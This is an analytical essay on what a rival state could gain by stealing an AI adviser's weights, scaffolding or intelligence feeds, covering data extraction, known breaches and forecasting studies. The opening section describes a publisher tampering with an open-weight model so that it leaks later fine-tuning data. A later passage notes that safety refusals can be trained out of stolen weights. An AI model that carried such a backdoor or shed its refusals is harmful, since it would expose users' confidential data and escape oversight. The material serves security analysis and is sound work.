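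Fine-tuning data can leak badly under the right conditions. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports recovering up to 94.9 percent of the questions in a fine-tuning set from a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. This is an upper bound because, unlike an ordinary thief, the attacker in the test knew the opening words of every question, and someone had tampered with the original model before fine-tuning so that it would reveal later training data.

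However, a rival that publishes open-weight models could have the second one. A foreign ministry that downloaded such a model and fine-tuned it on its diplomatic cables would be trusting the publisher not to have tampered with it. If the publisher had, the publisher's government could start extracting the cables with only a copy of the ministry's version or an account on it. This is an inference from a laboratory result, but it weakens the case for open-weight models as the private option. A ministry that used retrieval instead of fine-tuning would not face this risk.

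In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. Ahmed and colleagues could compare the output with the printed book. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) plants phone numbers in emails, gives the model the words before a number, and counts a success only if the model completes the digits exactly. A thief would usually have neither the preceding words nor the right answer. A model asked for an agent's name can produce a plausible one whether or not it has memorised the real one. The thief could look at the probability the model assigns to each name and compare the names with travel records or other intelligence. An unreliable list could therefore still help a counter-intelligence service, which might only need to cut a thousand suspects to twenty.

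The experiments also miss some leaks because they count only exact or nearly exact text. A spy could learn whether the prime minister would fight over the port without recovering the minutes word for word. If a model trained on the minutes kept predicting that her government would back down unless an ally sent ships, that would be a serious leak, but a test for matching passages would not detect it.

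Weights also reveal what kind of data a model was trained on. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a method that uses a fine-tuned model's weights to pick text similar to its training data from a large collection. In some cases, a model trained on the selected text performed nearly as well as the original. According to the paper, nobody knows exactly how much information about training data can leak from weights. A thief who applied the method to a government's model could learn what subjects the classified reports in its training data covered, but could not recover the reports themselves, since they would not be in the thief's collection.

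The percentages from novels and phone numbers therefore don't show whether the rate for intelligence reports would be higher or lower. A reasonable guess is that a thief would recover scattered facts mixed with made-up ones, and that separating them would take a lot of work.

### The Pentagon's plan to train on secrets

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned to let companies train models on classified data. Until then, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, models on classified networks could process secret documents but not be trained on them. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with security clearance. Officials planned to try unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite images.

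Experts feared leaks to staff without clearance, but Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at CSIS, told German that a model trained on too little data cannot do its job, while one trained on enough "knows too much."

A model trained on a government's own reports would be harder to steal than the commercial model it came from, but losing it would be worse, because a thief who copied the weights would get traces of every report in the training set rather than a single folder. The government would presumably have to guard the weights as closely as the most sensitive document used to train the model.

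The Pentagon's "military-tuned" models do not seem to have been trained on secrets. The phrase comes from Vincent's September article about the models on GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's chat platform. An earlier article, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), reports that these models are approved for sensitive but unclassified data. The military's version of ChatGPT is meant for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) also describes it as a tool for unclassified work.

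"Tuned" may refer partly to how readily a model answers. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", a detail The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. A thief who stole such a model would get one that seldom refuses, but could also produce one from ordinary weights with some further training.

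Commercial models also run on the Pentagon's classified networks. In May seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to deploy their products there, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). Deploying a model on a classified network does not require training it on classified data. In September a Pentagon official described a shortage of secure computing power, which also suggests that large-scale training had not begun, although fine-tuning takes far less computing than building a model. A thief who took the Pentagon's weights in late 2026 would therefore probably find few or no classified reports in them. That would change if the March plan went ahead.

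### What the scaffold adds

The same weights can perform very differently in different scaffolds, the software that runs around a model. A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it in few moves. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for OpenAI's newest model with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's model, lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows long.

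| How much reasoning the model was set to do | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, were the best scores with the first and second scaffolds, respectively. At the maximum setting, the test cost about $17,000 with the second scaffold and $26,000 with the first. The weights were the same throughout, so the scaffold must account for the gap.

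In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the standard scaffold hurt its models by deleting their private reasoning after every move, so they had to work out the game afresh each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, then found a similar effect in its own runs with the newer model.

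ARC-AGI-3 differs from advisory work. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize warns that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. They also depend heavily on remembering a long series of moves. Keeping the model's reasoning might help an adviser that follows a crisis for two months, but it would matter much less for a single question about a port. The results still show that a rival running stolen weights in poor software could get far less from them than the owner does.

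Forecasting is closer to what an adviser does. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI systems predict real events, including geopolitical ones. It surveyed 39 developers after the autumn 2025 tournament, and its *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concludes that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone is using a leading model. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, finds that the top five systems with scaffolds beat the same kind of system without one by 5 to 11 points per question, on a score that compares each forecaster with the others. Leading models improve by about 0.9 points a month, so the review equates a good scaffold with around nine months of progress in models.

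Nine months is longer than the gap of about four months between open-weight models and the best ones on sale. If both figures are right, a rival with an open-weight model and an excellent scaffold would forecast better than one with stolen weights and no scaffold. But the nine-month figure comes from the five most successful systems, and some of their lead was probably luck. The full range of 5 to 11 points corresponds to roughly six to twelve months. The same review finds that the choice of model matters most, and that good scaffolds began to stand out only after nearly all developers had adopted leading models.

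### Copying the scaffold

A good scaffold may be easy to get. *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting* notes that the winner of one tournament published his code, which runs several web searches in parallel, combines the results and averages multiple forecasts. ARC Prize has published both of its scaffolds, and OpenAI named the settings that made the difference in its article. A rival that stole Astra's weights could start from this public material. Because it would be running the model itself, it could also save the reasoning that OpenAI hides from its customers.

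The stolen weights may even help the thief rebuild the scaffold. In another ARC Prize experiment, Astra could run its own code, and for each game it wrote programs to read the board, search for moves and plan ahead. For a maze with moving guards, it built a route-finder, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols. Since a strong model can write some of its own scaffold, not having the owner's version is less of an obstacle. *Helpful vs. Harmful Complexity for Forecasting* also questions whether scaffolds are worth much effort, because developers tend to build the easy improvements into the next model.

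The difficult part is connecting the scaffold to everything else. Code that queries a ship-tracking database is useless to a rival that has no such database, or has one that arranges its records differently. The Pentagon's change of supplier gives a rough idea of how long this work can take. The Pentagon ordered staff to stop using Anthropic's models around the end of February 2026, and on 10 September its technology chief told reporters, including Vincent, that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved. Maven had moved months earlier. Contracts and security approvals probably caused much of the delay, and a rival in a hurry could shorten those steps. But if the work took even four months, a stolen copy of a model on public sale would no longer have a lead over open-weight models.

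A government's own scaffold would also be worth stealing because it would show a rival how to avoid detection. In the port example, a neighbour that copied the code would learn which ships the system watches and what sets off its warnings, and could then prepare without triggering them. This would work until the prime minister's staff changed the settings, which they would have little reason to do unless they discovered the theft.

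## Can classified intelligence and government data be taken?

A rival could steal some of the secret intelligence that feeds an AI adviser, as well as the model itself, but it would have to keep tapping the feed to stay up to date. Hackers and insiders have copied huge stores of government records, and Chinese hackers have operated for years inside phone networks around the world. How much a rival gains from the data varies a lot. For example, a secret report about the rival's own navy mostly contains things the rival already knows.

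### Copying a store of records

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) handles personnel records and background checks for much of the federal government. In June 2015 it disclosed a breach by hackers whom American officials linked to China. According to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016), the hackers took four sets of data. They first took manuals, which presumably helped them find their way around, and then copied the background-check records in July and August 2014. In December they took 4.2 million personnel records from a connected data centre at the Interior Department, and on 26 March 2015, less than a month before OPM detected them, they took 5.6 million fingerprints.

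The background checks were probably the most valuable data taken. Dark Reading's *OPM* reports that they covered 21.5 million people, including 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million spouses or other members of their households. The files held family, health and financial histories, and some included findings from investigators' interviews. A foreign intelligence service could search them for officials with large debts or with relatives living under its control. A former senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA) called the data "crown-jewels material", according to The Intercept (2016).

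The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the committee's Republican staff, estimated that the breach would harm national security for more than a generation. Robinson (2016), in *The final word on the OPM breach?*, notes that the committee's Democrats rejected at least some of the report, and the Republicans had an interest in making a Democratic administration look careless. Their estimate is still plausible for part of the data. Fingerprints don't change, and someone who was 25 in 2014 could hold a security clearance until about 2050. Other details become outdated sooner, because people pay off debts and change jobs.

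Newly stolen data can update data stolen earlier. *Stolen FBI data reveals employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September 2026 that stolen staff data showed which FBI analysts work on China, Russia and electronic surveillance. ShinyHunters, a hacking group, claimed responsibility. A government that had both this data and the family and financial histories from 2014 could match analysts' current jobs to their personal histories, though there is no public evidence that any government has done so.

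Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took a very different set of records in 2013. The House Intelligence Committee (2016) estimated that he stole 1.5 million classified documents. Most of them concerned military, defence and intelligence programmes and had nothing to do with individual privacy, according to the committee's summary as quoted by The Washington Times (2016). The committee was hostile to Snowden, and its figure counts documents taken, which may be far more than any foreign government has read. It cited a Defense Department review that still listed 13 high-risk issues in June 2016, three years after the theft. Eight of them concerned the department's own capabilities, and the committee gave a conditional warning that American troops would be in more danger in a future conflict "if" Russia or China had the information.

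Some of the Snowden documents lost their value to a thief as soon as newspapers published them, since every government could then guard against the methods they described. The agencies' loss lasted longer, and the committee found that some of the disclosures sped up an existing decline in their ability to collect intelligence on foreign targets. Disclosing how a feed works can therefore damage it, even if the thief never taps it.

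In 2013 a haul this large would have overwhelmed most intelligence services. At ten minutes each, 1.5 million documents would take 250,000 hours to read, or a year's work for about 125 people. A language model with retrieval can now search that much text for a single name or harbour. A rival could therefore probably learn more from the same documents today, and from other files it copied years ago and never read.

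### Tapping the phone networks

A feed is harder to take, but Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-backed hackers, came close to taking one. By the end of 2024 American officials had identified nine US telecommunications companies among its victims. Fortune (2024) reported that the hackers collected the dates, times and recipients of a large number of customers' calls and texts, and in some cases the audio and the texts themselves. Officials said most of these customers were probably in the Washington area, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). Call records alone can reveal a lot. For example, a neighbour planning a blockade could learn from them that a defence ministry had suddenly begun phoning a port authority every night.

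The hackers also reportedly reached the lawful-intercept systems, which phone companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. An intruder there could learn whose lines the police and the FBI are listening to. The public evidence is thinner than for the theft of call records. Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* names the intercept systems in its headline, while TechRepublic's *Salt Typhoon Cyber Spies Breached 80+ Nations, FBI Warns* (2025) refers more loosely to "surveillance systems". In August 2025 the NSA, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and allied agencies issued a joint advisory that lists data the hackers may seek from phone companies. The list includes customer records, the content of communications and passwords, but not wiretap orders.

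A breach in 2026 is better documented. On 17 February the FBI noticed unusual activity on an unclassified system that holds the results of court-authorised tracking of calls and internet use, along with personal details of people under investigation. According to Thomas (2026), in *FBI Warns Congress*, the FBI later confirmed that it had classified the breach as a "major incident", and several outlets cited officials who suspected China. A source told Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026), in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*, that the system is also related to how the bureau manages wiretaps and foreign intelligence warrants. Reid and colleagues could not establish whether the breach was connected to Salt Typhoon.

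Official accounts differ on how long Salt Typhoon has been active. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2025), a joint advisory, dates the operations to at least 2021. TechRepublic's account of the same announcement gives 2019, with more than 200 American organisations and over 80 countries affected. The dates may differ because the advisory covers a set of intrusions that only partly overlaps with Salt Typhoon. The latest official account seems to be a speech on 19 February 2026 by Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI cyber official. According to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026), he also estimated that the intrusions had affected more than 80 countries and described the threat as "still very, very much ongoing".

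If the earlier date is right, the campaign had lasted about seven years by then, though individual taps may have been much shorter. For example, the group was inside one US National Guard network for months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

The hackers did not need exceptional skill. According to the joint advisory, they had considerable success with publicly known flaws, and investigators had not seen them use any previously unknown ones. According to CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*, a report that CISA commissioned in 2022 warned that outsiders could readily compromise American phone networks from anywhere in the world, but the agency withheld it from the public for four years. So governments with much smaller cyber forces than China's could probably tap some commercial networks too.

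### Keeping a tap open

An intruder who taps a feed, rather than copying a file, has to stay in the network. According to the joint advisory, the intruders did this by changing the lists of addresses that a router lets in, opening unusual connection points and building encrypted tunnels that blended in with normal traffic. They usually kept several ways into a network, so that closing one would not shut them out. They also often broke into mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether anyone had noticed them. The agencies therefore advised defenders to find every way in before acting and then, where possible, to close them all at once.

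Each of these steps creates another chance of discovery. In 2024, after months of searching, T-Mobile's cybersecurity chief and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised system in a data centre in Washington state, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers*. But finding an intruder doesn't always end the intrusion quickly. The FBI had been investigating another Chinese group, QTFY, since at least 2019. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* reports that the group still got into three national laboratories in 2024, and that officials didn't seize the web domains that gave access to its main tools until August 2026.

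A government can also limit what a phone tap reveals by using end-to-end encryption, which Machtinger recommended. It lets only the sender's and recipient's devices read a message. If officials moved their conversations to encrypted apps, an intruder in the phone network could still see some of the traffic but could no longer read or hear what they were saying.

An owner that discovers a tap could leave it in place and use it to mislead whoever is listening. In the port example, the prime minister's staff could plant a report that an ally's submarines had already arrived, and the neighbour might postpone its blockade. This is an inference, since none of the public accounts of Salt Typhoon describes a trick like this. It would also be awkward to carry out, because the prime minister's own analysts and AI model use the same feed, and the false report would distort their estimates too unless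 someone kept it from them.

The mere possibility of false reports makes a tap less valuable. A careful rival would check stolen reports against its own sources before giving them to its AI adviser, so it would get the most from a tap if its own intelligence were already good. The owner has less power over files that a thief has already copied. It might have planted false documents beforehand, but it can't change the thief's copies.

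### Feeds on classified networks

Salt Typhoon tapped commercial phone companies, whose equipment has to connect to the outside world, but a state's most secret feeds usually run on separate networks. WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) reports that American intelligence agencies generally keep their classified systems off the internet. It also reports that in November 2026 the CIA and at least two other agencies found that hackers had got into an unclassified system for analysing open sources, such as websites, social media and commercial databases. The hackers did not reach the classified systems.

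IBTimes UK's *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach* notes that officials said the breach affected no classified system, and that the early reports did not establish whether anyone had copied anything. On 4 December the New York Times reported that officials suspected hackers tied to China, who had used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* says China's embassy stated that it opposes hacking and objected to the use of cybersecurity to "smear" the country. A system like this might be useful to a rival even if it held no secrets. If it kept a record of searches, that record could show that American analysts had become interested in a particular harbour.

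The publicly known breaches of American government systems in 2026 mostly involve unclassified systems. This is some evidence that isolating classified networks protects them, but it can't show that no classified feed has been compromised, because governments have good reasons to hide such a loss.

To tap an isolated network, a rival would probably need an insider or a hidden device. Snowden, a single insider, carried out an enormous stock of documents, but he then fled and could not supply the following month's. An insider who stayed in the job could keep copying, at the risk of getting caught each time, but could hardly pass on a whole feed of satellite images as it arrived. The rival would be more likely to receive reports the insider had selected, days or weeks late. That could be good enough for a question about the next two months, but not for tracking ships.

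### One secret, two governments

Suppose the neighbour in the port example steals the prime minister's file on its own navy. The file lists eleven warships at a northern base, estimates that the navy has fuel for six weeks and gives 3 May as the date of the blockade. The neighbour already knows where its ships are and how much fuel they have, but it learns that she knows the date, and therefore that someone told her. Only nine people were supposed to know, including an official in the shipping ministry. The neighbour can arrest him, or pick a new date and let him go on reporting the old one. If the fuel would really last only three weeks, it also learns that her analysts overrate its strength, which helps if it is bluffing.

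Suppose the prime minister's spies steal the neighbour's file on her country. Its description of her harbour defences is less accurate than her own navy's, but it predicts that she will give in unless an ally sends ships. She can now ask the ally for ships, or make a public promise that would be hard to break. The file also quotes a remark from a meeting of six ministers, so she knows that the neighbour has a source among the ministers or their staff, or a microphone in the room.

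In both cases the thief learns little new about its own forces from the file, but a good deal about what the other side knows and how it found out. The main effect may be on the owner. Suppose that, on the invented scale used earlier, the prime minister's decisions rate 70 and the neighbour's 50. If the stolen file raises the neighbour to 52, and the prime minister falls to 64 because she has lost her agent, the gap shrinks from 20 to 12. Three quarters of that change comes from her loss, and the neighbour's AI adviser has hardly improved.

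An exception is that some leaders get poor information about their own country because their subordinates are afraid to report bad news. Such a leader might learn from a rival's file that half of his tanks don't run, though he might suspect that the rival had planted the file.

The value of stolen data also depends on who steals it. A list of people the FBI is watching is valuable to a government with spies on it but nearly useless to others. The OPM files would help a country that recruits agents in Washington far more than they would help a small state with no such operation, unless the small state could sell them.

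Intelligence about third countries keeps more of its value when stolen. Suppose the prime minister's country and its neighbour import grain from the same exporter, and she has a secret report that the exporter will ban exports in the autumn. Neither government knows the exporter's plans from its own records, so a stolen copy would help the neighbour about as much as the original helps her. Both could buy early, though she might pay more because the neighbour was buying too.

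The Salt Typhoon hacks offer some evidence that such data is useful to whichever state holds it. The agencies wrote that data stolen from phone companies, hotels and transport companies could allow Chinese intelligence to track its targets' communications and movements around the world. This is only the nearest available parallel, because China was collecting raw data itself rather than stealing another government's reports. The value of a stolen report also depends on whether the thief shares the victim's interests. A report on an election in a distant country may be valuable to a state with a military base there but worthless to a thief with no similar stake in that country.

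| What the thief copies | What it adds to the thief's advice | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's reports on the thief | Little about the thief's own forces, but a lot about what the owner knows and how | Agents and methods that the thief can now identify |
| The owner's plans and records about itself | A lot about its intentions and weak points | Surprise, until it changes its plans |
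| The owner's reports on a third country | About as much as they add to the owner's advice, if both states care about that country | Exclusive knowledge, and perhaps the source if the thief tips off the third country |

### Tax, health and supply records

Governments also hold large amounts of data collected without spying, such as tax returns, health records, supply inventories and files on past decisions. Hackers could copy much of it in a one-time theft, as they did with OPM's personnel records. The agencies that hold this data may protect it less well than spy agencies protect their secrets. The Intercept reported that OPM spent only $2 million on cybersecurity in 2015, a small fraction of what other federal agencies spent. The QTFY group got into the networks of the US health department and the Federal Reserve. IBTimes UK reports that a breach at the Department of Agriculture in November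 2026 affected mapping, contracting and a tool for paying farmers.

Most of this data describes the owner's own country, so a rival couldn't use it for the same purpose. The owner's AI adviser could use tax records to estimate how much a new fuel duty would raise. A rival with the same records would learn little about its own taxpayers, though it might learn which of the owner's regions a trade embargo would hurt most. Some health data is an exception. A model trained on millions of patients in one country to recognize the symptoms that precede heart failure could work fairly well in another, though it would help the rival's doctors more than its leaders.

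Supply records could be the most dangerous to lose. A military can use a list of the interceptor missiles in each depot to plan resupply, but a rival that copied the list could work out how many days of attacks would use them up. The rival would have to act quickly, because the numbers change with every delivery. To keep its copy current, it would have to return for new data and would face the same difficulties as someone tapping a feed.

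Records of past decisions and their outcomes stay useful for longer, and an AI adviser could learn a lot from them. The proposal to optimise a model on the US National Security Council's summaries of past debates depends on that idea. Suppose the prime minister's government has kept 30 years of forecasts, decisions and results. The records might show that her navy usually takes two weeks longer to prepare than it promises, and that sanctions usually take twice as long to work as officials expect. Her adviser could correct for both. The neighbour could use the finding about sanctions in its own planning, though cautiously, because it has different trading partners. From the finding about the navy, it would learn how long it has before her ships can respond, though this would not help it run its own fleet.

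The neighbour could also fine-tune a model on the records of her government's decisions over 30 years and use it to predict how her ministers would react to an exercise near the port. The prediction might be poor, since a government faces few serious crises in 30 years and her ministers may be new. But her government could make the records useless only by changing how it behaves, not by changing a password or moving a ship, and it might not know that it needed to.

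## How much does secret information add to the quality of advice?

On the questions researchers have tested, secret information seems to improve forecasts only slightly, and better forecasting methods improve them more. For decisions that depend on questions like these, a government would probably lose little of its advisory edge if a rival tapped its intelligence feeds. But the tests mostly use questions whose answers become public within a year or so, such as who will win an election. Secrets probably matter far more when a few people are hiding a decision they have already made, such as the date of a blockade.

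The ideal experiment would give secret information to a random half of a group of forecasters and compare the two halves' forecasts. None of the studies below did this, so their evidence is indirect.

### Scoring a forecast

Most of the studies use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose the prime minister's adviser puts the chance of a blockade at 30 percent:

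- If the blockade happens, the score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.
- If it does not, the score is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.

Lower Brier scores are better, and researchers average them over many forecasts. Someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. A confident mistake scores much worse. For example, a 95 percent forecast of a blockade that never happens gets 0.90. Averages from different sets of questions aren't comparable, because some questions are harder than others.

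### How well analysts with secrets forecast

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from internal reports of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. Fifteen analysts of the Middle East and Africa made them between 2005 and 2011. One forecast put the chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months at 1 in 10. The average Brier score, where 0 is perfect, was 0.074, and 94 percent of the forecasts fell on the right side of 50 percent. Someone who always gave the overall percentage of predicted events that happened would have scored 0.24.

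These are very good results, but they don't show how much the secrets contributed, because nobody without a clearance forecast the same events. Mandel and Barnes compare the Canadian analysts, whose forecasts explained 76 percent of the variation in outcomes, with the political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, the best of whom explained about 20 percent. They suggest that analysts forecast more carefully because they have to defend their work to managers and sceptical officials. The analysts may also have had easier questions, but in a follow-up that drew on 3,622 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes did not find that easy topics accounted for the skill.

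The Canadian analysts were also too cautious. Mandel and Barnes moved their forecasts to more extreme points on the unit's own scale, for instance from 75 to 90 percent. This cut the typical gap between the stated chance and how often the events happened from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points, without any new information about the Middle East. The correction would probably work less well on new forecasts, because Mandel and Barnes chose it after they knew the outcomes.

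### Amateurs against a classified market

American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network from 2010 to 2020. Staff used points to buy and sell shares in events, and a share's price served as the market's estimate of the event's probability. The market drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, 2022). The agencies' research arm also paid teams of outside researchers to collect and combine forecasts from the public. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 100 percent.

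In 2015 Seth Goldstein, who managed that programme, and colleagues compared the two on 139 geopolitical questions from 2013 and 2014. The Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than the classified market, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the project's successor company. That method combined "superforecasters", the project's most accurate participants, with thousands of ordinary participants, though the popular version of the finding is that amateur superforecasters alone beat analysts with access to secrets by 30 percent. The 30 percent figure appeared in a Washington Post column in November 2013, when fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed, so it may have come from earlier data.

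*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the consultancy Arb Research, examines the claim and attributes part of the gap to the way the Good Judgment Project combined its forecasts. The project's own prediction market, whose traders had no access to a classified network, did about as well as the classified market. The plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the classified market. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a statement from the project that fits this account. The statement puts the project's lead over the classified market at 25 or 30 percent, which was about the superforecasters' lead over the project's own market.

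The comparison between the two markets is the most informative because they used roughly the same method but differed in access to secrets. It suggests that secrets added almost nothing. However, people with accounts on a classified network had not necessarily read the relevant secrets. A commenter on the Arb review, who had co-written a paper on forecasting in government, pointed out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble as a break from work. A market should let the few who do know something bet heavily and move the price, but the classified market had few traders and only points at stake. The secrets might therefore have been useful to a handful of people without affecting the market's average noticeably.

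The same commenter suggested that secrecy might even have hurt the analysts' forecasts, citing experiments in which people gave information more weight because it was secret. If the analysts did the same, a classified report no better than a newspaper article would have moved their forecasts more than it should have.

### Before and after reading the report

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared analysts' forecasts before and after they read restricted intelligence. The study used 99 forecasts from 41 reports that American agencies regarded as high-quality work. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports each covered some of the questions. For each question, they gave their own probability, read the report, and estimated the probability it implied. They then adjusted that estimate for later news and gave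 their own probability again. Stastny and Lehner also posted the questions on the classified market.

The probabilities that readers took from the reports had an average error of 0.416, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50 percent would score 0.5. Adjusting for later news reduced the error to 0.394. The market's error was 0.302, an improvement on the reports about five times as large as the one from later news. The market also had later information than the reports, but its lead was smallest on the questions with the longest delay, which suggests that later information was not the main reason for the lead.

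Both the report writers and the market traders had clearances, so that comparison is about their methods. The readers' own forecasts are better evidence of what secret information adds. After reading a report, readers became more accurate 113 times and less accurate 91 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 37 cases, reading a report moved their forecast away from its conclusion, and they became more accurate in 32 of those. A report's account of what was driving events may therefore have been more useful than its prediction.

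Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputes part of this. He found that the probabilities readers took from the reports closely followed their own opinions, so the reports may have been better than they looked. He also calculated that the readers' own Brier scores improved by more than a fifth, from 0.194 before reading to 0.150 afterwards. The market scored 0.188.

The 0.150 is doubtful, however. Mandel gives a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.355 for those scores. The largest possible value for scores between 0 and 1 with that average is 0.357, which would require every answer to be 0 or 100 percent, but Stastny and Lehner mention a reader who moved from 60 to 25 percent. The calculation may have used rounded forecasts. Even if the gain is real, the readers had also seen later news and had more time to think, so it can't all be attributed to the reports. The count of 113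 against 91 is safer evidence, and it suggests that the reports helped a little, if at all.

### AI forecasters without secrets

The effect of information is easier to isolate with AI forecasters, because a developer can switch off a model's search tool and ask the same question again. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model each search the news and make a forecast. A supervising model looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them, and a statistical correction then offsets the models' tendency to forecast too close to 50 percent. The system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a public test that draws questions from several sources. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, it did slightly worse than the market price.

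Alur and colleagues conclude that search is critical to AI forecasting. Earlier systems, including one that Halawi and colleagues described in 2024, followed a fixed search procedure. Letting the model choose each search based on what the last one found gave far better results, but the system also needed many separate forecasts and the correction to match superforecasters. Its results show how much a model loses without current information, but they don't measure how much a government gains from secrets, because the system searched news that anyone could buy.

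If a government runs its AI adviser on an isolated network with poor access to public news, the missing news could harm the advice more than the secrets improve it. This is an inference. The government can avoid the problem by copying public sources onto the network every hour.

Information can also reach a model in a very compressed form. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces the ForecastBench leaderboard from 20 April 2026, which uses an index derived from the Brier score on which higher is better. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 70.9. The best AI system with search scored 67.9, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67.8 without search, because the test gave it the crowd's forecast, a single number that summed up the research of many people. A rival that stole only the "30 percent" from the prime minister's assessment, and none of the intelligence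 behind it, might likewise get much of the assessment's value as a forecast, though it would get little help in deciding what to do.

AI forecasters have improved quickly using information that is public or can be bought. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested leading models on 464 questions and found they scored better than the human crowd but well behind a group of experts. In February 2026 Metaculus said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. But in July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported that AI systems had matched superforecasters, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. On 5 September an AI won a season of the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and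 fifth.

The cup's winner was a bot that Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. One of the startups, Mantic, gives its system specialist data from behind paywalls, which is probably the nearest commercial equivalent to a secret feed. Mantic has also worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. According to Hindustan Times, it is unclear whether such extras are decisive. One season is weak evidence because luck affects the ranking, and the people who enter the cup are not necessarily the best in the world.

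AI may also reduce the value of some secrets by finding more in public sources. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose writer works with the forecasting startup Preseen, reports that Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. These sources were public, but few foreign ministries would have had someone free to read them. If every government's AI can do this, secret reports will more often contain information that a rival could have worked out from published documents.

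### Information gains and method gains

The studies use different scales, so each result in the table compares only the two things named in its row.

| Comparison | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment's own market and the classified market | Access to secrets | About equal |
| Good Judgment's best method and the classified market | Method and access to secrets | The side without secrets was 34.7 percent more accurate |
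| Readers before and after a restricted report | The report, later news and time to think | More accurate 113 times, less accurate 91 times |
| Reports as written and reports adjusted for news | Later news | Average error fell from 0.416 to 0.394 |
| Reports and the classified market | Mainly method | Average error fell from 0.416 to 0.302 |
| Canadian forecasts before and after correction | Arithmetic only | Typical gap fell from 12.7 to 4.6 points |

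Changes of method produced the clear gains, while extra information produced small or uncertain ones. AI can also gain from better models and scaffolds, and the review of forecasting tournaments discussed earlier measured both on one scale. No public study measures secrets on that scale, so nobody can say how many months of model progress a satellite feed is worth. The human evidence suggests that it is worth few months on ordinary geopolitical questions.

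### Questions the tests leave out

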